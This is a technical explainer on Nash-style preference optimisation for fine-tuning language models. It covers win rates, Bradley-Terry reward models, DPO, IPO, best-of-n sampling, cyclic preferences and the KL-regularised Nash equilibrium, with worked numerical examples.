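# Nash-style preference optimisation: training language models to win comparisons on average or in the worst case

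## What do these methods compare, and against whom?

Nash-style preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning large language models on judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". The usual approach turns these judgements into a score for each response and trains the model to score highly. Nash-style methods skip the score and train the model to win the comparisons themselves. The methods differ in their choice of opponent. Some fix the opponent in advance, while others look for a model that no opponent could beat more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the family its name.

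### Policies, preferences and win rates

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. Researchers call this probability distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

These methods train models using a preference function, written P(y beats y'). In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. The two responses' probabilities of winning add up to one, so a response compared with itself has a value of 0.5. The function measures how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that half the population strongly wants one and half strongly wants the other.

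The preference function is unknown, so developers estimate it with a preference model, a network that takes the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then correcting it with supervised learning on human comparisons.

A win rate extends the comparison from single responses to whole policies: it is the probability that a response drawn from one policy beats a response drawn from another. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy in training gives a short answer 75% of the time and a long one 25% of the time, and its opponent gives a plain answer 60% of the time and a technical one 40% of the time. Let the preference function take these (invented) values:

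| | against the plain answer | against the technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| short answer wins | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| long answer wins | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The short answer wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% of its comparisons, and the long answer wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%. The policy's win rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 63.5%. With many prompts, the win rate is also averaged over the prompts.

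A win rate depends on both policies, so it means very little unless the opponent is named. With everything else unchanged, the same policy wins 67.5% of the time against an opponent that always gives the plain answer and 57.5% against one that always gives the technical answer. The best reply also changes, from the short answer against the plain one to the long answer against the technical one.

### The standard method: one score per response

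Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same comparisons but soon leaves them behind. Developers first fit a reward model, a network r that reads one response at a time and gives it a number. They then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In symbols, training maximises

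average of r(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and the number τ sets the price of drifting apart.

What connects the scores to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about where preferences come from:

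P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Solving for the reward gives τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparison data. It still assumes that preferences come from scores.

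This is a strong assumption because it rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A beats B and B beats C, each more than half the time, then A must have a higher score than B, and B a higher score than C. A therefore outscores C and must beat it more than half the time. The formula even fixes how often, because the odds multiply. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, each at odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Cycles are ruled out whatever the exact curve. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, pointed out that transitivity follows for any model in which each option has its own value and the option with the higher value is preferred.

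The fitting procedure still returns scores when the data break the assumption. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate free score for each response, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average chance of beating a response drawn from the pool that supplied the comparisons. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Ordinary RLHF therefore has an opponent too, the mixture of responses shown to annotators, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Changing the mixture can change the ranking even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues consider this a drawback of reward models. A preference model depends far less on where the responses came from, because it takes both of them as input.

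### Do preferences really run in cycles?

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that in many economic situations utility theory does not even approximate what people prefer. He cited observed circular preferences and said they are to be expected when people judge by several criteria at once.

Tversky tried to produce cycles. He built five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with neighbours differing by 1/24 in probability and 25 cents in payoff. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbours and take the bigger payoff, but to choose the more probable win when the gambles were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of this pattern, kept eight, and offered each of them every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight showed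 cycles, five of them at the 0.05 significance level. The first participant chose each gamble over the next one between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time.

In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Among the 15 participants who passed the screening, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. Because people choose inconsistently, some triples would be intransitive even if the underlying preferences were transitive, and the best-fitting transitive model of the same data predicted 19.9%.

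These results are easy to overstate. Tversky designed the options to yield cycles, picked the participants most likely to show them, and wrote that he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general. He also listed seven earlier studies, including May's, that had found no significant violation. When he tested 36 new students without screening them, 13 met his criterion for a circular pattern on the original gambles, and only 6 did after he widened the gaps in probability. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the lasting controversy to an analysis that did not allow each participant a different true preference order. Someone who wavers between several rankings, each of them consistent, can also produce choice frequencies that form a cycle. That is a serious problem for psychology,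 but it matters much less for fine-tuning, where the preference function contains only those frequencies.

Later work has found stronger cases, again with purpose-built options. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after allowing for the possibility that people have transitive preferences but choose noisily. The Steinhaus-Trybula paradox inspired the design. It shows that there can be random numbers A, B and C where A is more likely than not to exceed B, B to exceed C, and C to exceed A.

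A policy's responses are random draws too, so the paradox also applies to win rates. Suppose three policies each produce three responses with equal probability, and the response with the higher quality score always wins. The first policy's responses score 2, 4 and 9, the second's score 1, 6 and 8, and the third's score 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine pairings, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine. The policies therefore form a cycle, even though their responses can be ranked perfectly. This kind of cycle doesn't prevent a search from finding a best policy, since a policy that always gives the response worth 9 beats all three. But it is a problem for anyone who ranks finished models by their head-to-head results.

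Aggregation is the best reason to expect cycles over the responses themselves. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Munos and colleagues get the same two-thirds cycle from milder opinions, with three equal groups that each hold one firm preference and are indifferent between the other pairs. If the data cover the three pairs evenly, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to either population gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

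Examples like these prove that a population of sensible people can have cyclic preferences, but we can't infer from them how often annotators' preferences over real responses are cyclic. A language model judge could also produce cycles, because it reads both responses together and its verdicts don't have to fit a single ranking.

### The game

In the cycle of A, B and C, a policy that always gives the same response loses most of its comparisons to some opponent. If it always gives A, for example, an opponent that always gives C wins two times in three. As in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Such a policy wins exactly half its comparisons, whatever the opponent does.

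Munos and colleagues treat this as a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the win rate of their policy over the other player's, and the second player's payoff is one minus that win rate. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, note that subtracting one half from the preference probability makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by switching alone. Because the players have the same options and the same aim, both can choose the same policy at equilibrium. This policy, called the Nash policy, wins at least half the time against every opponent.

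The idea comes from the theory of voting. In 1965 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed that an election without a clear winner should end in a lottery, with the candidates' chances set so that no other lottery would be preferred to it on average. Peter Fishburn developed the theory of these maximal lotteries systematically in 1984. A candidate who beats every other by majority wins the lottery with certainty. If there is no such candidate because the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several candidates. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists.

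Halpern and colleagues recount how others then rediscovered the idea independently, as the "game theory method" in voting research and as the "von Neumann winner" in work on duelling bandits. In a duelling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won, which is already close to preference training. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Wang and colleagues with bringing the goal into reinforcement learning from human comparisons in 2023. Munos and colleagues, whose paper first circulated that same year, added a KL penalty, tried the method on text summarisation and named it Nash learning from human feedback. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty, their Nash policy is the same as the maximal lottery of the 1960s.

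### Three jobs for a reference policy

Papers in this field lean heavily on the words "reference policy", and the words can cover three different jobs.

One role of π_ref in the formula above is to anchor the KL penalty, which means it determines how heavily each departure from the starting model is penalised. RLHF and DPO both need this anchor, and so does the usual version of the two-player game, in which both players are penalised for moving away from it.

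A fixed opponent in training does something else. Cai and colleagues keep the two apart when they describe identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method from Azar and colleagues. IPO maximises

P(π beats μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here μ is the policy to beat, and π_ref is the policy to stay near. Developers choose μ beforehand and never update it. They can use the same model for both, but μ could also be an older model, a stronger one, or the mixture of sources behind a dataset. For a given μ and π_ref, the best policy has an exact formula, much like the one for RLHF.

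Finally, after training, an evaluator collects responses from the new model and a baseline, and asks people or a judge model which are better. Munos and colleagues, for instance, used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare their trained policies with one another and with an RLHF model. A high win rate shows that the optimiser met its objective if the baseline was the fixed opponent in training, or some transfer to a new opponent if the baseline played no part in training. In either case, results against one baseline don't show how the policy would fare against the opponent best suited to beat it.

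The average-case objective is to find the policy π with the highest win rate against one fixed opponent μ, which means maximising P(π beats μ) over π. The worst-case objective is to find the policy with the highest minimum win rate across all opponents, which means maximising over π the minimum over π' of P(π beats π'). Most practical versions add a KL penalty to these objectives.

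## What does it mean to maximise the win rate against a fixed policy?

The average-case objective with its KL penalty is the formula that IPO maximises:

P(π beats μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Because the opponent μ never changes, each response y has a fixed win rate against it, P(y beats μ), which is the average of P(y beats y') over the responses y' that μ produces. The policy's win rate is the average of P(y beats μ) over its own responses. Average-case training is therefore RLHF with a response's win rate as the reward instead of a Bradley-Terry score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it this way for the case where the opponent is the reference policy.

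Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest win rate, since an average can't exceed its largest term. In the blue-sky example, that is the long answer, which has a win rate of 68%, compared with 62% for the short answer.

### The best policy has a formula

With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats μ) / τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove this in a few lines. Divide the objective by τ and write it as a single average over the policy's responses:

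average of [P(y beats μ) / τ − log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The bracket equals log(π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats μ) / τ) / π(y)), and the numerator inside that logarithm is Z · π*(y). The whole expression is therefore

log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. So π* is the only maximiser.

Suppose the reference policy gives the short answer 75% of the time and the long one 25%. At τ = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp((0.68 − 0.62) / 0.1), or about 1.8, which raises its probability from 25% to 38%. At τ = 0.01 the factor is about 400 and the probability is 99%.

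Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds between two responses cannot change by more than a factor of exp(1/τ). This limit distinguishes the plain win rate from RLHF and DPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the formula to study what happens when only the opponent changes.

### RLHF and the win rate belong to one family

Azar and colleagues place both objectives in a family they call Ψ-preference optimisation. Its members maximise

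average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, y' comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The derivation above still works, with the average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) in place of the win rate.

If Ψ is the identity, the objective is the plain win rate. If Ψ is the logit, log(q / (1 − q)), it turns each preference probability into log-odds, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over the opponent's responses leaves r(y) minus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective therefore reduces to the RLHF objective, which doesn't depend on the opponent.

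Log-odds and plain win rate give different weights to the same improvement. In log-odds, going from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning counts about as much as going from 99% to 99.3%. In plain win rate, the first improvement counts about thirty times as much as the second.

Log-odds also have no upper limit. Azar and colleagues consider two responses where everyone prefers the first. The Bradley-Terry model can only match this with an infinite difference in scores, so the DPO solution always gives the first response, however large τ is. Suppose we instead maximise the plain win rate, and the opponent and the reference policy each choose either response with equal probability. The first response then has a win rate of 3/4 and the second 1/4. The best policy gives the first response 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, so the penalty still keeps the policy close to the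 reference when τ is large.

A small sample of annotators will often agree unanimously even when people in general do not. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resists this problem better than DPO does, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise attributes DPO's problem to its implicit reward, which is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term.

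Azar and colleagues also compared IPO and DPO on four responses with these preference probabilities, to which the last column adds the average against a uniform opponent:

| | beats 1 | beats 2 | beats 3 | beats 4 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| response 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| response 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| response 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
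| response 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured response 4, which no other response beats. DPO favoured response 1, which the paper attributes to response 1's 99% win rate over response 2. That can't be the full explanation, because by the Borda rule, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs would also put response 4 first. The sampled data or the training must have contributed.

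The table shows that a small change in one win rate can change which response has the highest average log-odds. Response 1 has average log-odds of 0.60, and response 4 has 0.82. If response 1 beat response 2 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, its average log-odds would rise to 1.18, the highest in the table, although its average win rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### IPO turns the objective into a regression

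Developers can't train a model directly from the formula for π*, because Z is a sum over every possible response and the win rates are unknown. They could estimate the win rates with a preference model and then run reinforcement learning, but IPO avoids both steps.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log(π*(y) / π*(y')) − log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y')) = (P(y beats μ) − P(y' beats μ)) / τ.

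The left side, which we call the margin of y over y', measures how far training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses. Azar and colleagues draw pairs of responses from μ and minimise the squared difference between the margin and the right side. They prove that π* is the only solution, provided that μ and π_ref can produce the same responses. If there are three possible responses and μ produces only two of them, infinitely many policies fit equally well, because the third is never compared with the others.

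The right side still contains two unknown win rates, while a dataset usually holds one verdict per pair. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with that verdict, counted as 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. The verdict is the wrong target for any single pair, but they prove that the substitution changes the loss only by a constant. This is because the margin is one term for y minus another for y', and each response is compared with random opponents from μ, so its verdicts average out to its win rate. The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from μ. That condition fails if, for example, a dataset always pairs one model's response with another's.

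Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target for the margin is 1/τ, and with the loser first it is 0. Combining the two gives the IPO loss:

(margin of the winner over the loser − 1/(2τ))².

The IPO loss is a least-squares regression of the margin onto a fixed target, so it starts rising again once the margin passes that target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which means multiplying the winner's odds against the loser by about 148.

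When annotators disagree about a pair, least squares fits the average target. Suppose there are only two responses, equally common in the data, and 70% of annotators prefer the first. The first response's margin then has a target of 5 in 70% of comparisons and −5 in the other 30%, for an average of 2. The formula for π* gives the same margin, since the win rates against a uniform opponent are 0.6 and 0.4, and their difference divided by τ is 2.

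Azar and colleagues tested the loss on toy problems. In one, the dataset compared each pair of three responses once, and the results gave a consistent ranking. The policy trained with DPO always gave the top response at every value of τ they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. They left tests on language models to later work. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops an online version of IPO, which draws fresh pairs from the policy during training.

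In practice the IPO loss controls less than the derivation suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, explain that the optimiser can therefore make both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. In their experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The uniqueness proof doesn't prevent this, because it assumes comparisons that cover every response, and a finite dataset covers almost none of them.

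*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a loss of zero doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes more likely than the loser. If the reference policy made the loser 1,000 times more likely and training multiplies the winner's odds by 148, the loser is still almost seven times more likely. This is intended, because the KL penalty is there to stop the policy from overturning a strong prior because of one comparison.

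### Is win rate the right thing to measure?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They consider every way to give a model a single score, with the prompts, opponent and preference function fixed, and impose two conditions.

Preference-consistency applies when there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each have one fixed response to it. The score must then be a strictly increasing function, h, of the probability that people prefer the model's response. Prevalence-consistency requires the score for a mixture of models, prompts or opponents to be the average of the individual scores, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, if a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of A's score plus 30%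 of B's.

Together the conditions leave very little freedom in choosing the score. Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same response, and prompts and opponents break down in the same way. By prevalence-consistency, the score must therefore be a weighted average over the simplest cases, which have one prompt and one response from each side. Preference-consistency fixes the score in each of these cases, so the overall score is the average of h(P(y beats y')). The family of objectives from Azar and colleagues uses the same average before the penalty, with Ψ in place of h.

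The paper's subtitle, *Everything should be understood through win rate*, goes further than the theorem. The theorem allows any increasing h, so average log-odds qualify just as the plain win rate does. It also gives no basis for choosing the opponent. Prevalence-consistency is a substantial assumption, because it excludes every score that isn't a simple average. One excluded score is the lowest win rate that any opponent can force. In the two-thirds cycle of A, B and C, this score is 1/3 for each single response, so prevalence-consistency would require 1/3 for an equal mixture too, but the mixture scores 1/2. People who care about the worst case therefore have good reason to reject the condition.

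Gui and colleagues raise a different limitation. Win rate isn't appropriate when quality has an absolute scale, because a narrow win and a huge one should then count differently.

Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, the policy that always gives a top-scoring response maximises the average for every h and against every opponent. With the penalty, the choice of h matters again, because log-odds and win rates then lead to different trade-offs between raising the average and staying close to the reference policy.

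### A lower loss without a higher win rate

Zhang and Ranganath also show that a policy's DPO loss can improve while its win rate gets worse. One reason is that the loss only covers pairs in the data. Suppose response A is slightly better than B, response C is terrible, and the dataset contains only A and B. A policy that ranks A above B but almost always answers with C has a low loss and a very poor win rate.

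Drawing fresh responses from the policy during training closes this gap, but the loss still measures the wrong thing. The DPO loss measures how well the preference probabilities implied by the policy match the annotators' choices. Accurate predictions and winning responses are different goals. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly:

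| | A | B | C | DPO loss | win rate against start | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| policy P | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| policy Q | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Policy Q wins more often than P and stays closer to the starting policy, yet its loss is higher. Its probability ratios imply that B beats C 97% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, and the loss penalises this overconfidence. But Q wins more often because it hardly ever gives C. The differences are tiny, so the example proves that the mismatch exists but doesn't show that it is large in real training.

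IPO has the same weakness. Its ideal solution maximises the average-case objective, but reducing the squared error during training doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by measuring their win rates. In their theory, optimising the win rate directly is the better approach, but it did worse than expected in their experiments because the optimisation was difficult.

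They also derive what developers can expect from a much simpler method: draw two responses from the starting policy, keep the one the annotator prefers, and fine-tune on the winners. If the policy learns to imitate the winners perfectly, its win rate against the starting policy is

0.5 + 2 × (the variance of P(y beats μ) across the starting policy's responses),

where μ is the starting policy itself, and with many prompts the variance is averaged over them. If all its responses are equally good, the variance is zero and training achieves nothing. If responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins, their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/12 and the new policy wins two times in three.

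### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling extends this from two draws to n and needs no fine-tuning. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It is an average-case method whose fixed opponent is the reference policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to work out the win rate of best-of-n sampling against the reference policy. The sampler draws n responses and the opponent draws one, all from the same policy, so each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. If there are no ties, the sampler wins with probability n/(n + 1). The usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

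Gui and colleagues asked how this compares with the highest win rate that any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. With a strict ranking, a response's win rate against the reference policy is simply its percentile q among the reference policy's responses. The average-case formula multiplies the response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(q/τ), while best-of-n multiplies it by n · q^(n−1). The two curves have different equations but similar shapes. Gui and colleagues' formulas give these results:

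| n | KL from reference | best-of-n win rate | highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is still under one percentage point. Other selection methods can do worse. Beirami and colleagues analyse one that keeps sampling until a response passes a threshold. If the threshold admits the top quarter of responses, this method wins 87.5% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.39, while best-of-8 wins more often at a lower KL divergence.

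These results depend on strong assumptions. One score ranks all the responses (so there are no cycles), the higher-scoring response always wins, and no single response is common enough for ties to matter. The same reward model selects the response and decides which response wins the comparison. If annotators sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response, the win rate falls below n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues show that both formulas are only upper bounds when responses can repeat. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n almost always gives the good answer, but the opponent also gives it half the time, and they tie. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rate levels off at 75% and the KL divergence at log 2, about 0.69. Under the formulas, the win rate would approach 100% and the divergence would grow forever. The win-rate formula is accurate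 when n times the probability of the most likely response is small, and the KL formula when n² times that probability is small. Long, open-ended answers can meet these conditions, but answers to "What is the capital of France?", one of their test prompts, do not.

Best-of-n also requires n generations for every answer. Gui and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate best-of-n. Their method, BoNBoN, combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best of n responses with an IPO loss on the best and the worst. Because they know the mathematical form of the best-of-n policy, they can calculate the target margin, which is about 18 at n = 8, instead of tuning it.

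They tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using an off-the-shelf reward model both to label the data and to judge the results. BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in response length. DPO and IPO runs with comparable win rates made responses much longer, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these differences in length, so two policies can be equally close to the reference by that measure and still produce very different responses.

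## What changes when the opponent is the strongest one possible?

Average-case training controls the win rate against one opponent, the μ chosen in advance. Cai and colleagues point out that IPO therefore gives no protection against a policy stronger than μ. Worst-case training drops μ and maximises the minimum of P(π beats π') over all opponents π'. We can picture this as a game in which the developer first commits to a policy π and the opponent then picks the π' that beats it most often. The opponent's choice can depend on the probabilities in π but not on which response π will sample.

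To find the worst opponent for a fixed policy, it is enough to check opponents that always give the same response, because no mixture of responses does better than the best single one. The same is true in average-case training without a penalty. Suppose the blue-sky prompt has only two possible answers, and the long one beats the short one 70% of the time. A policy that gives the short answer 75% of the time wins 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 35% of comparisons against an opponent that always gives the long answer and 55% against one that always gives the short answer, so its worst case is 35%.

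### Why the best guarantee is one half

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because the opponent can be the same policy. Both responses then come from the same distribution, so each side wins half the time.

It takes more work to show that some policy guarantees that win rate. Let v be the highest win rate a player can guarantee when moving first.

1. Both players have the same options, and one player's win rate is one minus the other's. If the opponent moves first, the opponent can guarantee v and no more, which leaves our player with 1 − v.
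2. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference to what either player can secure. Our player gets v when moving first and 1 − v when moving second, so v = 1 − v.
3. Therefore v = 1/2.

The theorem requires the win rate to be linear in each player's probabilities, which it is because it is an average. It also requires the set of allowed policies to contain every mixture of its members. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) assume this explicitly in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by requiring a convex and compact policy class. The set of all probability distributions over a finite list of responses meets this requirement, but a short list of finished models does not. A developer who had to choose one of the three cyclic policies from the Steinhaus-Trybula example, each of which loses five comparisons in nine to another, could guarantee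 a win rate of only 4/9. Picking one of the three at random for each response restores the guarantee to 1/2.

If a policy π* wins at least half the time against every opponent, then two copies of π* form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can win more than half the time by switching to another policy.

If the policy can be chosen separately for each prompt, the guarantee also holds on every prompt. Otherwise, an opponent that won more than half the time against π* on one prompt could copy π* on all the others and win more than half its comparisons overall, which would contradict the guarantee.

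### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A Condorcet winner is a response that wins at least half its comparisons against every other response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that an equilibrium with a deterministic policy exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If always giving y is an equilibrium policy, then y wins at least half the time against every other response, so it is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, a policy that always gives a Condorcet winner wins at least half the time against any opponent, so it is an equilibrium policy. When there is no Condorcet winner, as in the cycle of A, B and C, a Nash policy has to randomise.

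This result depends on the payoff as well as the preferences. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games whose payoff is Ψ(P(y beats y')), the same transformation used in the family from Azar and colleagues. For the equilibrium to choose Condorcet winners and to randomise when there are none, Ψ must meet two conditions. It must be at least Ψ(1/2) when the probability is above one half and lower than Ψ(1/2) when it is below, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) must never be less than 2Ψ(1/2). The plain win rate satisfies both conditions. Its square root fails the second, because the payoffs for a certain win and a certain loss add up to 1, while those for two even contests add up to 1.41.

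Randomising protects the policy because the opponent has to choose before the response is drawn. It doesn't protect the individual response, because in a cycle most people would prefer some other response to whichever one the user receives. Swamy and colleagues argue that such a solution at least never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, which is true of a balanced cycle but not in general. If one response beats every other 51% of the time, the Nash policy always gives that response, and the same 49% of people could lose out every time.

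### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues make both players pay for leaving the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

P_τ(π beats π') = P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

They justify the penalty by saying that a preference model may be more accurate on the kinds of responses the reference policy produces, and that developers may already know the reference policy is safe.

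The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because it counts in the first player's favour. The two payoffs therefore still add up to one, and a policy playing against a copy of itself still scores 1/2. But P_τ can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is no longer a probability.

The penalties also make the payoff concave in π and convex in π', instead of linear in both. Sion's more general minimax theorem covers this case, so an equilibrium exists and its value is again one half.

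To find the equilibrium policy, hold the opponent fixed at π*. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, and the first player has to maximise

P(π beats π*) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the average-case objective with π* in place of μ, so we already know its only solution. At equilibrium, π* must be the best reply to itself, which gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*) / τ) / Z.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives this condition and notes that any policy satisfying it is the Nash equilibrium of the regularised game.

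The formula matches the average-case one almost term by term:

| | average-case solution | regularised Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| starting probability | π_ref(y) | π_ref(y) |
| win rate in the exponent | P(y beats μ) | P(y beats π*) |
| price of drifting | τ | τ |
| opponent | fixed in advance | the solution itself |
| how to find it | evaluate the formula | solve an equation with π* on both sides |

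Both policies give zero probability to any response that the reference policy never produces. The limit of exp(1/τ) on changes in the odds also applies to both. Z differs only because the win rates differ. If a developer chose μ = π*, average-case training would also return π*.

Nobody knows π* beforehand. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that the obvious way to search for it, repeatedly replacing a policy with its best reply, is unstable because each new policy may be very different from the last.

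With only two responses, we can solve the equation by hand. In the blue-sky example, against an opponent that always gives the short answer, the long answer wins 70% of the time and the short answer wins 50%. Against an opponent that always gives the long answer, the long answer wins 50% and the short answer wins 30%. The long answer has a 20-point advantage in both cases, and therefore against any mixture of the two opponents, so the formula multiplies the long answer's odds by exp(0.2/τ). If the reference policy gives the long answer 25% of the time and τ = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, and π* gives the long answer 71% of the time.

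Average-case training against any mixture of these two answers would produce the same policy. The choice of opponent can only matter when there are at least three possible answers, because one answer's advantage over another may then depend on the opponent's answer.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

A game can have many Nash policies without a penalty, but only one with it. For example, if people are indifferent between two responses, every mixture of them wins exactly half the time.

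Munos and colleagues prove this with a general condition for uniqueness in games with concave payoffs. The fixed-point equation allows a shorter proof. As in the average-case derivation, the objective against π* equals a constant minus τ · KL(π ‖ π*). An opponent that plays π instead of copying π* therefore loses exactly τ · KL(π ‖ π*). Since the copy would have scored 1/2,

P_τ(π* beats π) = 1/2 + τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

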